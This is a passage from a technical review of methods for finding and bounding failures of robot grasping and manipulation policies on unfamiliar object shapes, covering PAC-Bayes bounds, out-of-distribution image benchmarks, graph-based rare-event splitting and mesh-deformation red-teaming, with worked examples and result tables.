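Testers usually set some objects aside and measure success on those. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC is "probably approximately correct") can bound the failure rate on new objects using only the policy's training objects. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) applies the theory to robots, using "environment" for anything outside the robot, such as the object it has to grasp. The tester needs N environments drawn independently from some distribution D, and a simulator or a robot to run them. The tester doesn't have to write down D or find coordinates for the space of environments, which makes the method attractive for object shape.

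The theory covers policies with a random element. Before a rollout, the robot draws its network weights from a probability distribution. The engineer fixes an initial distribution P₀ before seeing any of the objects, and training turns it into P. If a failure costs 1 and a success 0, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the N training objects,

C(P) ≤ Ĉ(P) + √[ (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N ]

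C(P) is the failure rate on new objects from D, and Ĉ(P) is the failure rate on the training objects. KL(P‖P₀), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the policy from its starting point, so a policy fitted closely to its training objects gets a weaker guarantee. The penalty shrinks as N grows and does not depend on how complicated the objects are.

The researchers trained a simulated arm on 2,000 objects from ShapeNet, a library of more than 50,000 3D models. A tighter version of the bound guaranteed a success rate of at least 70.6 percent on new ShapeNet objects, with 99 percent confidence. The arm then succeeded on 82.0 percent of 1,000 objects it had not seen. An ordinary confidence bound calculated from those 1,000 results is about 79 percent, which is higher than the PAC-Bayes guarantee and much simpler to compute. But PAC-Bayes doesn't need the extra 1,000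 objects, which is an advantage when objects are scarce.

In *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020) get a stronger result for mugs. Their policy learns from human demonstrations, which gives it a good P₀, and then trains on 500 simulated environments, each with its own mug. The guaranteed success rate is 93.0 percent, and the policy achieved 98.4 percent in 500 test environments. On a real arm, it lifted all 25 mugs in two rounds and 24 in a third. The mug it dropped was wider at the base than at the rim.

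But many of the 500 mugs are rescaled copies of the same originals, so they are not 500 independent shapes. The researchers took 50 mugs from ShapeNet, split them into three groups (for demonstrations, training and testing), and made the rest by rescaling. If the groups were equal, the training mugs all come from about 17 originals, and strictly speaking, the guarantee covers further rescaled copies of those 17. If the sample is taken to be the 17 originals, even the tighter bound could guarantee no more than 67 percent, and only if the policy never failed in training and never moved from P₀. The 98.4 percent is better evidence about new shapes, because the test mugs come from different originals, though again probably only about 17.

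The bound also assumes that the robot will encounter objects from the same distribution D. Nine of the 25 real mugs were narrower or heavier than any in the simulation, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, even though the arm did well. The bound would also give no guarantee for an arm sold in a country where people drink from bowls.

Majumdar and colleagues extend the bound to a shifted distribution D′ whose divergence from D is below a known limit. They test this on a simulated vehicle that steers between cylinders, which are wider on average in the test than in training. With 5,000 training environments, allowing for the shift lowers the guaranteed success rate from 93 to 80 percent, while the actual rate under the shift is about 92 percent. They could calculate the divergence because both distributions were known and differed only in the cylinders' radius. Nobody can calculate it for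 the shapes of mugs in two countries. If the second country has a kind of mug that never occurs in the first, the divergence is infinite and the bound is useless.

A follow-up, *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning by Combining Generative Models* (2021), uses generative models to construct P₀ and combines them with a limited number of real environments. It still requires the real environments to be independent draws from the distribution the robot will face.

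### Testing on unfamiliar shapes

*OOD-CV* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduces an image-recognition test set that deliberately breaks the same-distribution assumption, one factor at a time. The researchers took ten categories of object, such as chairs, buses and aeroplanes, from an existing collection of photographs. They looked for test images that differ from the training images in only one of five respects: shape, pose, texture, surroundings or weather. They found many candidates by searching the web for odd combinations like "car+hotdog", and threw out images that were unusual in several ways at once.

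For shape, they could also use the original photographs. Each was labelled with the 3D model that most resembled the object, which let them divide the images so that no shape appeared in both training and testing. Three annotators also removed training images that looked too much like the test images. This isolates shape without parameterising it, but the separation depends on human judgement and a limited stock of 3D models.

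Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OOD-CV-v2*, enlarged the test set to include 2,250 examples of unfamiliar shapes. ResNet-50, a standard image network, correctly classifies the object in 83.9 percent of ordinary test images but only 68.7 percent of those with an unfamiliar shape. This sample of shapes is much larger than the 49 printed objects, though nearly half of the examples are chairs or aeroplanes. The researchers also picked the images for being unusual, so the 15-point drop doesn't give an overall failure rate. If one object in ten has an unfamiliar shape, overall accuracy falls by 1.5 points, but the benchmark doesn't measure how common such shapes are.

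Training on altered copies of the images, the usual remedy for weak robustness, does almost nothing for shape. AugMix, which blends each image with distorted versions of itself, raises accuracy in unusual weather from 71.5 to 74.5 percent, but accuracy on unfamiliar shapes only from 68.7 to 68.9 percent. The researchers suspect that such methods change an object's appearance but not its geometry. A network with an explicit 3D model of the object helped more. When the task was to estimate an object's orientation, it was right for 51.7 percent of unfamiliar shapes, compared with 43.5 percent for an ordinary network.

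They also tested images that were unusual in two ways. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, except those for detection (finding and labelling the objects in a picture), which use a separate scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Ordinary images | New shape | New texture | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object | 83.9 | 68.7 | 67.6 | 45.7 |
| Detection | 40.6 | 34.9 | 34.6 | 10.6 |
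| Estimating orientation | 62.4 | 43.5 | 51.4 | 33.1 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the effects amplify each other in all three tasks. The figures support this for the first two but not for orientation, where the combined loss of 29.3 points is about the sum of the separate losses. The interaction is strongest in detection, where a new shape or a new texture alone lowers performance by about 6 points, and both together lower it by 30.

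## How can a failure search move between objects that have no coordinates?

Running a policy on every object in a collection is practical when a few rollouts per object are enough, but not when failures are rare and also depend on camera angle, lighting and the mug's position on the table, because each object then needs its own rare-event search. Gao looked for a way to search the collection and these numeric factors together.

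Gao writes each test condition as a pair (x, y), where x lists the parameterised factors and has an ordinary prior p(x). The other part, y, is one of M collected examples, such as a scanned mug or an image of a mug's surface, each with probability 1/M. The prior and the collection together form a semi-empirical distribution. A failure search looks for pairs with r(x, y) ≥ r\*, and the failure rate is P(r(X, Y) ≥ r\*), with X drawn from the prior and Y from the collection. Every failing pair contains a real example, whereas Gao's searches through a generative model often found fake ones.

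The obvious method is to loop over the collection and estimate a failure rate for each y separately. Gao estimates that this would take about 100 million network evaluations per example. At the 600 images a second that Gao's renderer produces, the loop would take more than five years for 1,000 examples.

Estimating every example's own failure rate takes that much computation. Estimating the average over the collection takes less, because a single splitting run can spread its samples over many pairs. But the random walk inside splitting then has to move in y as well as in x, and the numbers 1 to M are only labels. Mug 17 need not resemble mug 18, and choosing the next mug at random would make the walk lose its locality.

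### A graph over the collection

Gao restores a notion of nearness between examples with an encoder, a neural network that turns each example into a short code of numbers. The encoder comes from a variational autoencoder, which trains it together with a second network that rebuilds the image from its code. Images that look alike usually get similar codes. Gao links each example to the ones with the nearest codes to form a graph. The examples that y links to are its neighbourhood, N(y).

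A walk on the graph only steps from one collected mug to another, so every test uses a collected mug rather than a shape generated from a code. A generative model would instead turn a point halfway between two codes into a new mug.

In an invented example with six mugs, each mug's code is a single number. We keep the camera and everything else in x fixed, so each mug has one landing error. An error of 3 cm or more counts as a failure.

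| Mug | Code | Landing error | Two nearest mugs | Neighbours after adding missing return links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 cm | B, C | B, C |
| B | 1 | 0.5 cm | A, C | A, C |
| C | 2 | 1.4 cm | A, B | A, B, D |
| D | 4.5 | 1.8 cm | C, E | C, E, F |
| E | 6.5 | 2.6 cm | D, F | D, F |
| F | 9.5 | 3.4 cm | D, E | D, E |

A tester can check such a graph for locality, meaning that linked objects have similar errors, before relying on it. With the links in the last column, linked mugs differ in landing error by 0.86 cm on average, compared with 1.51 cm for all pairs of mugs. If the two figures were about equal, the codes would not help find risky mugs.

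### Searching the graph for failures

Gao's failure search works as follows:

1. Pick a starting example y and use ordinary splitting to look for values of x at which it fails. Record the failures and the highest risk found.
2. Among the examples tested so far, choose one with a high risk.
3. Test one of its neighbours in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.

Suppose the search starts at A, uses the links in the last column, and always expands the riskiest mug that still has an untested neighbour. It then reaches F, the only failing mug, on its fourth, fifth or sixth test. Testing the mugs in random order takes 3.5 tests on average, so the graph slows the search when there are only six mugs. The graph helps in a large collection where failures cluster, because once the search has found one mug whose handle is too tight for the finger, it can test similar mugs next.

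### Splitting over pairs

To estimate the failure rate, Gao keeps the splitting procedure and lets its random walk move through pairs. At level rᵢ, one step of the walk from (x, y) goes like this:

1. Choose at random whether to change x or y. Either add Gaussian noise to x, or replace y with a random member of N(y).
2. Compute the risk of the new pair (x′, y′). If it is below rᵢ, stay at (x, y).
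3. Otherwise, move with probability

min(1, [p(x′) / p(x)] × [g(y | y′) / g(y′ | y)])

Here g(y′ | y) is the probability of proposing y′ from y, which is 1/|N(y)| if y′ is one of the |N(y)| neighbours of y and zero otherwise. When the step changes only y and the link runs both ways, the acceptance probability simplifies to min(1, |N(y)| / |N(y′)|). Without this correction, the walk would visit examples with many neighbours too often. *Sampling Online Social Networks* (Qi, 2022) uses the same rule to sample Twitter users evenly, because a plain random walk over-samples users with many connections.

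In the six-mug example, the first level is 1 cm and the last is 3 cm, and the last column lists the links. Four of the six mugs have errors of at least 1 cm, so the first factor is 4/6. The walk then moves among those four, C, D, E and F. From E, it proposes D or F with equal probability. It always accepts F, but accepts D two times in three, because E has two neighbours and D has three. From C, it proposes A or B two times in three, and then stays at C because both have errors below 1 cm.

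In the long run, the walk spends a quarter of its time at each of the four mugs. Only F reaches 3 cm, so the other factor is 1/4 and the estimate is 4/6 × 1/4 = 1/6, which is correct because one mug in six fails. Without the correction, the walk would spend 20 percent of its time at F, and the estimate would be 13 percent instead of 17 percent.

Gao's thesis prints the two g terms in this formula in the wrong order. Siems (2019), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo on Finite State Spaces*, gives the correct order. Implementing the printed version would give an estimate of 10 percent for the six mugs. The order makes no difference if every example has the same number of neighbours and every link runs both ways.

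### One-sided links and islands

Links between nearest neighbours often run only one way. C is one of D's two nearest mugs, but two other mugs are closer to C than D is. Siems points out that the acceptance rule allows a move only if the walk could also propose the reverse move. The walk therefore rejects every step from D to C, because g(D | C) is zero, and every step from F to D for the same reason. If each mug links only to its two nearest, the graph splits into two groups, A-B-C and D-E-F, and the walk can't move between them.

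The failure search doesn't need reverse moves, but without them its results depend on where it starts. It can reach all six mugs from F, but only B and C from A, so a search that starts at A never finds the failure.

Islands do not bias splitting if the tester fixes the levels in advance, because the initial random draw gives each island its fair share of the samples on average. But in any single run the shares can be badly off, and the walk can't correct them. If the few samples that pass an early level all lie on one of two islands, the rest of the run never samples the other. Longer walks don't fix this, and *Estimating and Sampling Graphs with Multidimensional Random Walks* (2010) gives an example of a graph with two large disconnected parts, where extra steps would reduce the error only if the graph were connected.

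Adding the missing return links joins the two islands in the six-mug example, but a real collection may have islands with no links between them in either direction. The general repair is to let the walk jump. With a small probability ε, it proposes any example in the collection, so that

g(y′ | y) = ε/M + (1 − ε)/|N(y)| if y′ is a neighbour of y, and ε/M otherwise.

Gao mentions the option of mixing in a uniform distribution, and Qi gives the matching acceptance rule for neighbours. *Sampling Online Social Networks by Random Walk with Indirect Jumps* (2017) describes jumping as equivalent to adding one virtual node linked to all the others, which usually helps a walk spread faster on a poorly connected graph. If a tenth of the proposals are jumps, the walk on the one-sided six-mug graph accepts a step from D to C about 4 percent of the time instead of never. Jumps from C to D are rarer, but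 they are always accepted if D is above the current level.

Jumps ensure that the walk eventually reaches every example above the current level, but few jumps succeed at high levels. If one example in a hundred is risky enough and a tenth of the proposals are jumps, only about one proposal in a thousand is a successful jump.

A connected graph isn't enough either, because the walk can only use examples above the current level. If D's landing error were 0.8 cm, C would be cut off from E and F at the 1 cm level even with all the return links in place. Changing x can reconnect them, because D's error might exceed 1 cm at another camera angle, which would let the walk pass through D.

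### What the estimate converges to

The encoder only affects which moves the walk proposes. A poor encoder makes the estimate converge more slowly but doesn't change the value it converges to, provided the walk can reach every example. Gao therefore describes the estimate as converging to the true failure rate, even though it relies on learned codes. That rate is over the M collected examples, each with weight 1/M, not over all mugs.

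For some users the two are nearly the same. Gao's example is Amazon, which could collect every box it has ever handled and weight each one by how often it ships.

If a manufacturer has only a sample of customers' mugs, its estimate of the failure rate still has sampling error, which repeated splitting runs on the same collection can't reveal. Suppose the arm can fail with only one in every 1,000 mugs. A random collection of 1,000 then has a 37 percent chance of containing no such mug, in which case the failure rate over the collection is exactly zero.

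### The test on handwritten digits

Gao first tried the method on a network that classifies images. The collection was 10,000 images that the network classified correctly, taken from MNIST, a standard set of small pictures of handwritten digits. The continuous part x was a disturbance that could change each pixel up to a fixed limit. The risk was the highest score the network gave to a wrong digit minus the score it gave to the right one.

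Gao adjusted the limit to obtain failure rates between roughly one in 100 million and one in a million. The baseline was the same algorithm with the same number of network evaluations, but it chose y at random instead of from the neighbours. Gao ran both methods ten times at each setting. The graph search found more images that some disturbance could turn into a failure, although no more than about 35 of the 10,000. The baseline's failure-rate estimates had between 2 and 6.5 times the variance of the graph search's.

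### The test on mug keypoints

The other test, which was closer to robotics, used the network that locates keypoints on a mug for the robot arm. The risk was the distance between the predicted and true positions of a keypoint. The list x contained the mug's pose and scale, the camera pose and the lighting.

The collection y consisted of 1,000 MNIST digits, which Gao wrapped as textures, one at a time, around the same 80-vertex mug mesh. Because the shape never changed, this experiment provides no direct evidence about geometry, although the method was designed with geometry in mind. Collecting a large set of real objects would have taken more engineering than the project allowed.

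The table gives the estimated number of failures per million images for four definitions of failure. The ± figures show the spread over ten runs.

| Keypoint error that counts as failure | Naive Monte Carlo | Splitting with the graph | Splitting with random y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 cm | 262 | 254 ± 23 | 268 ± 19 |
| 4.0 cm | 65.6 | 67.1 ± 9.3 | 68.4 ± 13.4 |
| 4.5 cm | not run | 12.1 ± 2.3 | 15.8 ± 6.0 |
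| 5.0 cm | not run | 5.5 ± 1.6 | 6.6 ± 4.2 |

Both versions of splitting agree with the naive counts where those exist. The graph's advantage grows as failures become rarer. At 4.5 and 5 cm, the random version has about seven times the variance of the graph version, so it would need about seven times as many runs to match its precision. At 4 cm the factor is two, and at 3.5 cm the random version is slightly more precise. With ten runs each, two equally precise methods would differ in variance by a factor of four or more about one time in twenty, so the differences at 4.5 and 5 cm are probably real, but those at 3.5 and 4 cm could be chance.

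In failure search with thresholds from 4 to 5 cm, using the graph also found more textures that could cause a failure than random search did. At the high end of that range, it found about ten times as many.

These failures were still common enough to count by naive sampling. Gao continued each naive run until it had 100 failures, which at 4 cm takes about 1.5 million images, or 42 minutes of rendering at 600 images a second. Even at 5 cm, a run would have taken less than a day. The graph would save more time where each evaluation is slow, as in Kim's simulator, which is about a thousand times slower than Gao's renderer.

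To reach this speed, Gao also replaced the robot's keypoint network with a smaller one, which processes 800 images a second instead of 50 but has an average error of 1.3 cm instead of 0.4 cm. The failure rates in the table were measured with the smaller network and are probably higher than they would be with the robot's own.

Handwritten digits are also an easy case for a graph, because two digits that look alike get similar codes and probably affect the keypoint network in similar ways. With mugs, the encoder might fail to capture the few millimetres of handle opening that determine whether the robot's finger fits. The check on linked pairs would reveal this, but it would require some rollouts.

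### The failure rate of the whole arm

A keypoint error matters only if the mug ends up in the wrong place, so Gao went on to estimate the failure rate of the whole simulated system, from camera image to placed mug. Splitting can't handle all of it. A motion planner either finds a path for the arm or doesn't, which gives no graded score for the levels. Gao therefore separates perception from everything after it and uses the bound

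P(system fails) ≤ P(perception fails) + P(the rest fails | perception works)

where perception fails if the keypoint error exceeds 4 cm. Splitting had already given the perception term, 6.71 × 10⁻⁵. For the other term, Gao used the fact that planning and execution depend on the image only through the keypoints. A small generative model supplied realistic keypoint errors, which avoided rendering any images, and naive Monte Carlo ran until it had found 100 failures.

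Planning and execution failed at a rate of 0.00742, about 110 times the rate for perception. The bound for the whole system is therefore about 0.0075, and almost all of it comes from the parts without a neural network.

With perfect keypoints, planning and execution failed at a rate of 0.00678. Gao infers from the difference that a test which ignores perception errors might underestimate the failure rate. But a rate based on 100 failures has a standard error of about 10 percent, so the difference could also be due to chance.

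One retry after a failure cut the failure rate of planning and execution by a factor of 17, and three retries brought it down to 3.52 × 10⁻⁵. With three retries, the bound for the whole system is about one in 10,000, and perception accounts for two thirds of it. The factor of 17 implies that a retry fails about 6 percent of the time, eight times as often as a first attempt, presumably because some mug positions are hard for the arm to reach. If each attempt failed independently, one retry would have cut the rate by a factor of 135.

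The mug's mesh did not vary here either. Gao's system diagram lists "shape" among the parameters in x, but the parameters are those of the keypoint test, in which only the mug's scale changes.

### Later searches through graphs and embeddings

Later work offers ways to search a graph more efficiently than Gao's simple rule of expanding risky examples. *Bayesian Optimisation of Functions on Graphs* (Wan, Osselin and colleagues, 2023) fits a statistical model to the values measured so far and uses it to choose the next node. That should suit failure search over mugs, where each node takes many rollouts to test. *Global Optimization on Graph-Structured Data via Gaussian Processes with Spectral Representations* (2025) covers graphs whose links are also slow to discover, as they might be if comparing two mugs required aligning their meshes. Both methods search for the highest value on the graph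 and do not estimate a failure rate.

*RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan et al., 2024) changes the codes instead of the search. Gao's encoder learns only what the examples look like, whereas *RoboMD* trains its encoder on rollouts labelled as successes or failures. Training pulls together the codes of rollouts with the same outcome and pushes apart those with different outcomes. A second policy then learns to move through the space of codes towards failures. At each step, it assumes the outcome would match that of the nearest labelled rollout, so the search needs no new rollouts.

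This builds locality into the codes, at least for the labelled rollouts. Across four simulated tasks, the method was 61 to 80 percent accurate on changes it had not been trained on. Retraining a cube-lifting policy on the failures the method ranked highest raised the policy's accuracy from 68 to 93 percent, compared with 85 percent after retraining on all known failures.

The 21 changes in the cube-lifting test vary colour, size and lighting, but not shape. In a test on a real arm, Sagar and colleagues did swap objects, and the method correctly ranked bread, a previously unseen object, as more likely to cause failure than a red cube, a milk carton and a can of Sprite. But there were only four objects, and they also differ in colour, weight and softness, so the result is weak evidence about geometry. The method ranks likely failures but does not estimate a failure rate over a stated collection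 of objects.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, do estimate failure rates. They address the problem Gao had with the motion planner, where splitting needed a graded measure of risk. Their method encodes examples labelled as failures or normal cases. A formula they call a ruler then scores any new condition by how close its code is to those of the known failures. Splitting uses this score to set its levels, so the system itself only has to report success or failure.

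They tested the method on disturbed MNIST digits, with an average failure rate of 0.40 percent over 100 images. A standard version of splitting gave an estimate of 0.96 percent, while the five best rulers all gave between 0.40 and 0.41 percent. The rulers needed 660,000 to 715,000 evaluations per image, a modest reduction from the million used for the naive counts that served as the correct answer. The method also needs labelled failures before it can start, and those are hard to obtain when failures are rare.

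Wang and colleagues then estimated how often users would trick a chatbot into giving unsafe answers, using codes from a language model that judges safety. The type of ruler that was most accurate on digits was off by an average of 40 times the reference value. Another type came within 2.6 percent, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28 percent. Someone testing mugs would therefore need to validate a ruler again for every new kind of code. The researchers acknowledge that accuracy is limited by how well the codes separate failures from normal cases.

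*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a rare-event search to find failures of commercial driving planners. It reduces these failures to a few typical patterns, which cause collisions again in the same and similar scenarios. The search adjusts a noise model, which already has numeric parameters.

None of these studies applies splitting to a collection of object shapes. The graph method could now be tested this way, but its value for geometry is still a conjecture based on results with digits.

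Even with a good graph of shapes, a search can only test shapes in the collection. Suppose the robot's finger jams only in handle openings between 24 and 25 mm, and the collection has mugs with openings of 23 and 26 mm but none in between. Neither the failure search nor splitting will find the problem, however long they run. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* avoids this limit by deforming the mesh of one known object, which can produce the shapes in between.

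## Can deformations of a known object serve as the parameters?

Pushing the outer side of a mug's handle outwards by 1.5 mm widens its opening from 23 mm to 24.5 mm, which would expose the jam that a collection with only 23 and 26 mm openings misses. The size of the push is continuous, so a search can vary it in small steps, as it would vary friction or a camera angle. Goel, Wang and colleagues build a failure search on this idea in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*. The search starts from a nominal object, an unaltered mesh that the policy handles well, and looks for a plausible deformation that makes the policy fail, which they call a CrashShape.

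As a formula, the search looks for

θ\* = arg min S(D_θ(M)), over all θ for which D_θ(M) is plausible

Here M is the nominal mesh, θ is the list of numbers that describes a deformation, D_θ(M) is the deformed mesh, and S is the policy's success with the deformed object in simulated rollouts. The hard part is choosing what θ should contain. If θ listed the position of every vertex, nearly every value of θ would produce a crumpled shape, much as nearly every voxel grid produces a sponge-like one.

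### Moving a few points and letting the rest follow

Goel and colleagues put only a few vertices in θ. The tester marks some vertices as handle points, which the search moves, and others as anchor points, which stay fixed. (A handle point can be anywhere on the mesh, not just on a part like a mug's handle.) Each handle point's displacement has three numbers, for x, y and z, so with eight handle points θ contains 24 numbers. If θ included every vertex of a 10,000-vertex mesh, it would contain 30,000.

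If the handle points moved alone, they would stick out of the surface as spikes, so a program has to move the other vertices along with them. The researchers take this step from *As-Plausible-As-Possible* (2023), a method for editing meshes by dragging points. It gives each triangle a Jacobian, which is a 3 × 3 matrix that describes how the triangle stretches, shears and turns. Neighbouring triangles share edges, so they usually can't all follow their matrices exactly. The program therefore looks for the vertex positions that fit best:

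V\* = arg min ‖LV − ∇ᵀAJ‖² + λ‖KₐV − Tₐ‖², over all vertex positions V

The first term is small when the triangles change as the Jacobians J specify. In this term, ∇ measures how positions vary across each triangle, A weights the triangles, and L (the Laplacian) combines the two. The second term keeps the anchors in place. Kₐ selects them from the list of vertices, Tₐ contains their fixed positions, and λ sets how strictly they are held there. Without anchors, the solution would not be unique, because sliding the whole mesh sideways doesn't change any triangle.

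The Jacobians start at their values for the undeformed mesh. The program solves for V\*, sums the squared distances between the handle points and their targets, and adjusts the Jacobians by gradient descent to reduce that sum. It repeats these steps many times.

A one-dimensional example shows why this gives smooth shapes. Suppose a strip of clay has points at 0, 1, 2 and 3 cm. The first is an anchor and the last is a handle point with a target of 3.3 cm. Dragging only the last point would stretch the last segment by 30 percent and leave the other two unchanged. With the Jacobian method, the last point's position is the sum of the three segment lengths, so gradient descent changes all three equally. Each segment stretches by 10 percent, and the points end up at 0, 1.1, 2.2 and 3.3 cm.

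*As-Plausible-As-Possible* has a second stage that uses an image-generating network, applied to pictures of the mesh, to make the mesh look more realistic. Goel and colleagues leave this stage out. It raises the time for one deformation from 22 seconds to 10 minutes, and it made almost no visible difference on 15 everyday objects. It also distorted the metal connector of a USB plug, even though they had covered the connector with anchors to protect its shape, and left it over 60 times as far from the original as the first stage alone did. The researchers suspect that the network's training data included few USB plugs.

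### Choosing the points

A tester can choose the handle points by hand or leave the choice to a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. In the automatic version, a program first picks up to 25 candidate points spread over the surface, favoring symmetrical pairs, and marks them on four pictures of the object. The researchers send the pictures and the points' coordinates to ChatGPT-4o and ask it for several sets of handle points and the change each set could produce. In a second prompt, they ask it to pick the best set, mainly by whether similar objects exist in the real world, and then by how well the points could expose weaknesses in a grasping policy.

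For a bowl from the YCB set, the model proposed a group of points for widening or narrowing the rim, four points for changing the side profile, and two for adjusting the height or depth. Using only the last two would give a search space of six numbers. But one is on the rim and the other is near the base on the opposite side, and the search moves them independently, so it will tend to produce a lopsided bowl instead of a taller one. The prompt includes a note that realistic objects are often symmetrical, but the search doesn't enforce symmetry.

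The model is less reliable for industrial parts such as USB connectors, and the researchers recommend choosing by hand in such cases.

### The search

A simulator reports how often the policy succeeded but not how success would change if a handle point moved slightly, so the search has no gradient to follow. It works by trial and selection:

1. Draw ten candidate deformations at random, all close to the nominal object.
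2. For each candidate, pick half of the handle points at random and add Gaussian noise to their displacements.
3. Compute the ten meshes and run the policy on each, in many simulated trials with random starting poses.
4. Keep the candidates with the lowest success and copy them until there are ten again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for ten iterations, and return the worst shape found.

The copying resembles multi-level splitting, but the search has no acceptance rule that ties it to a prior, so the share of failures among its candidates is not a failure rate.

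Step 2 comes from *Solving Challenging Dexterous Manipulation Tasks With Trajectory Optimisation and Reinforcement Learning* (2020), in which Charlesworth and Montana used it to plan the movements of simulated robot hands that throw objects and spin pens. They compare it to mutation in DNA, where useful changes can't accumulate unless each generation alters only a small part of the sequence. Suppose a promising deformation has six handle points, and new noise on any one of them has a 20 percent chance of spoiling it. The deformation has a 26 percent chance (0.8⁶) of surviving if all six points get noise, and a 51 percent chance (0.8³) if only three do.

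The noise also has to be small, because larger noise often made the surface pass through itself. With even smaller noise, however, the search found only trivial failures. A complete search for one object and one policy takes half an hour to four hours on one GPU. With the second stage of *As-Plausible-As-Possible*, computing the hundred deformations alone would take almost 17 hours.

### A budget for the displacement

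A large enough deformation will defeat any policy, so Goel and colleagues let the tester set a limit. For M handle points with displacements d₁, …, d_M, they compute the average length

SS = (‖d₁‖ + … + ‖d_M‖) / M

They call this the smoothness score (SS), although it measures the size of the displacements. If SS exceeds the budget τ, the program multiplies every displacement by τ/SS before solving for the mesh.

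Suppose a mug has three handle points and the budget for their average displacement is 3 mm. The search produces displacements of (6, 0, 8), (0, 3, 4) and (0, 0, 3) mm, which have lengths of 10, 5 and 3 mm. The average length is 6 mm, twice the budget, so the program halves each displacement. The new displacements are (3, 0, 4), (0, 1.5, 2) and (0, 0, 1.5) mm, and their average length is 3 mm. Their directions haven't changed, so the mug bends in the same way but less.

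The budget limits the average displacement, not the largest. One point in this example moves 5 mm, and it could move 9 mm if the other two did not move. For a mug whose handle is barely wide enough for the robot's finger, a tester might prefer to cap each displacement separately.

### Results in simulation

The researchers tested four policies in three tasks. Contact-GraspNet, a widely used network that proposes grasps from depth data, had to lift 22 YCB objects and hold them while the arm shook sideways. Two policies plugged in a USB connector, one using a point cloud (a set of points on the visible surfaces) and the other using only the positions of the arm and the socket. The fourth policy opened drawers, and its score was how far the drawer came out.

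The table uses four measures:

- Drop: the largest relative fall in success among all the shapes tried. A fall from 80 to 20 percent is a drop of 75 percent. Part of it is luck, because it is the worst of about a hundred noisy results.
- Iterations: the average number of iterations before success had at least halved.
- Area: the area under the curve of the drop over the ten iterations. A perfect search would score close to 10.
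- Complexity: the median increase in the entropy of the angular deficits, the measure that EGAD uses, for the ten worst shapes.

| Task | Handle points | Drop | Iterations | Area | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping | Chosen by model | 76.3% | 7.3 | 5.26 | 0.041 |
| Grasping | Chosen by hand | 63.4% | 9.1 | 4.33 | 0.050 |
| Grasping | Chosen by model, with budget | 58.3% | 9.2 | 3.30 | 0.002 |
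| Drawers | Chosen by model | 61.9% | 10.0 | 4.90 | 1.517 |
| Drawers | Chosen by hand | 98.9% | 6.0 | 6.52 | 0.054 |
| Drawers | Chosen by hand, with budget | 44.7% | 10.0 | 1.97 | 0.021 |
| Plug, positions only | Chosen by model | 67.4% | 9.0 | 5.53 | 0.286 |
| Plug, positions only | Chosen by hand | 74.0% | 8.0 | 5.39 | 0.096 |
| Plug, positions only | Chosen by hand, with budget | 60.9% | 6.0 | 4.37 | 0.032 |
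| Plug, point cloud | Chosen by model | 77.7% | 6.0 | 6.85 | 0.358 |
| Plug, point cloud | Chosen by hand | 71.7% | 10.0 | 5.98 | 0.155 |
| Plug, point cloud | Chosen by hand, with budget | 43.4% | 10.0 | 3.85 | 0.044 |

Without a budget, the search at least halved the policy's performance in every task. The plug policy that works from positions receives no information about the plug's shape, so its failures must come from how the deformed plug sits in the gripper or touches the socket. The plug policy that uses a point cloud can also fail by misjudging the plug's shape. Goel and colleagues suggest that this difference is why the vision-language model chose better points for the policy with a point cloud, while people chose better ones for the policy without.

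On drawers, the model's choices were much worse than the human ones. They made the shapes far more complicated but reduced the policy's performance less.

The budget reduces the change in complexity by more than half in every task, and by about 95 percent in grasping. Grasp success still falls by 58.3 percent, which is good evidence that the policy has trouble with objects close to ones it can handle. The evidence is weaker for drawers and for the plug policy with a point cloud, because their drops of 44.7 and 43.4 percent are below the 50 percent that the researchers require for a catastrophic failure.

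### How much the search contributes

Goel and colleagues repeated the grasping test with simpler versions of the method to see which parts matter. In one, a program picked handle points at random from the candidates, choosing about as many as the vision-language model did. Another replaced the search with random Gaussian deformations. The table shows the drop in grasp success for each combination.

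| Handle points | Random deformation | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Picked at random from the candidates | 63.3% | 68.4% |
| Chosen by the vision-language model | 65.1% | 76.3% |

Randomly deforming randomly picked points achieves 83 percent of the full method's drop. It does as well as the full search with hand-picked points, which gave 63.4 percent. A tester with little time could therefore start with random deformations.

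The comparison also suggests that the deformations have some locality, and more of it when the handle points are on parts that matter for grasping. The search can beat random deformation only if what it learns from one shape helps it choose the next, and its advantage is 11 points with the model's handle points but 5 with randomly picked ones. With 22 objects and no reported spread, however, the 5-point advantage could be chance.

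Using all the candidates as handle points gives a drop of 71.4 percent, but the shapes gain over four times as much complexity as those from the full method. With up to 75 numbers to vary, the search can find bumpier objects that are hard to grasp for less interesting reasons.

### Training on the failures

Goel and colleagues then fine-tuned the two plug policies on the original plug and some of the shapes that had made them fail. They call this blue-teaming. They fine-tuned one copy of the position-based policy on CrashShape CS-1 and another on CS-2, each together with the original plug. They fine-tuned a single copy of the point-cloud policy on five CrashShapes and the original plug.

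| Policy | Trained on | Success on CrashShapes, before → after | Success on original plug, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions only | CS-1 | 25.0% → 87.8% | 96% → 87.5% |
| Positions only | CS-2 | 45.0% → 93.8% | 96% → 96.0% |
| Point cloud | Five shapes | 31.3% → 81.3% | 86% → 87.3% |

The gains are large, and the researchers also report gains on a real arm with printed copies of CS-1 and CS-2. After training on CS-1, however, success on the original plug fell by 8.5 points, so their conclusion that training preserves performance on the original is doubtful in that case. With 128 simulated trials per measurement, chance alone would rarely produce such a fall. The policy doesn't observe which plug it is holding, so learning to insert CS-1 may have made it worse at inserting the original, though the CS-2 result shows that such a loss isn't inevitable.

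These tests also use the same shapes for training and evaluation, so they don't show whether the policies became more robust to other deformations. Running the search again on the retrained policies would help answer that. If it found new failures just as quickly, the retraining would have fixed failures on individual shapes without fixing the weakness that caused them.

### Learning to propose deformations

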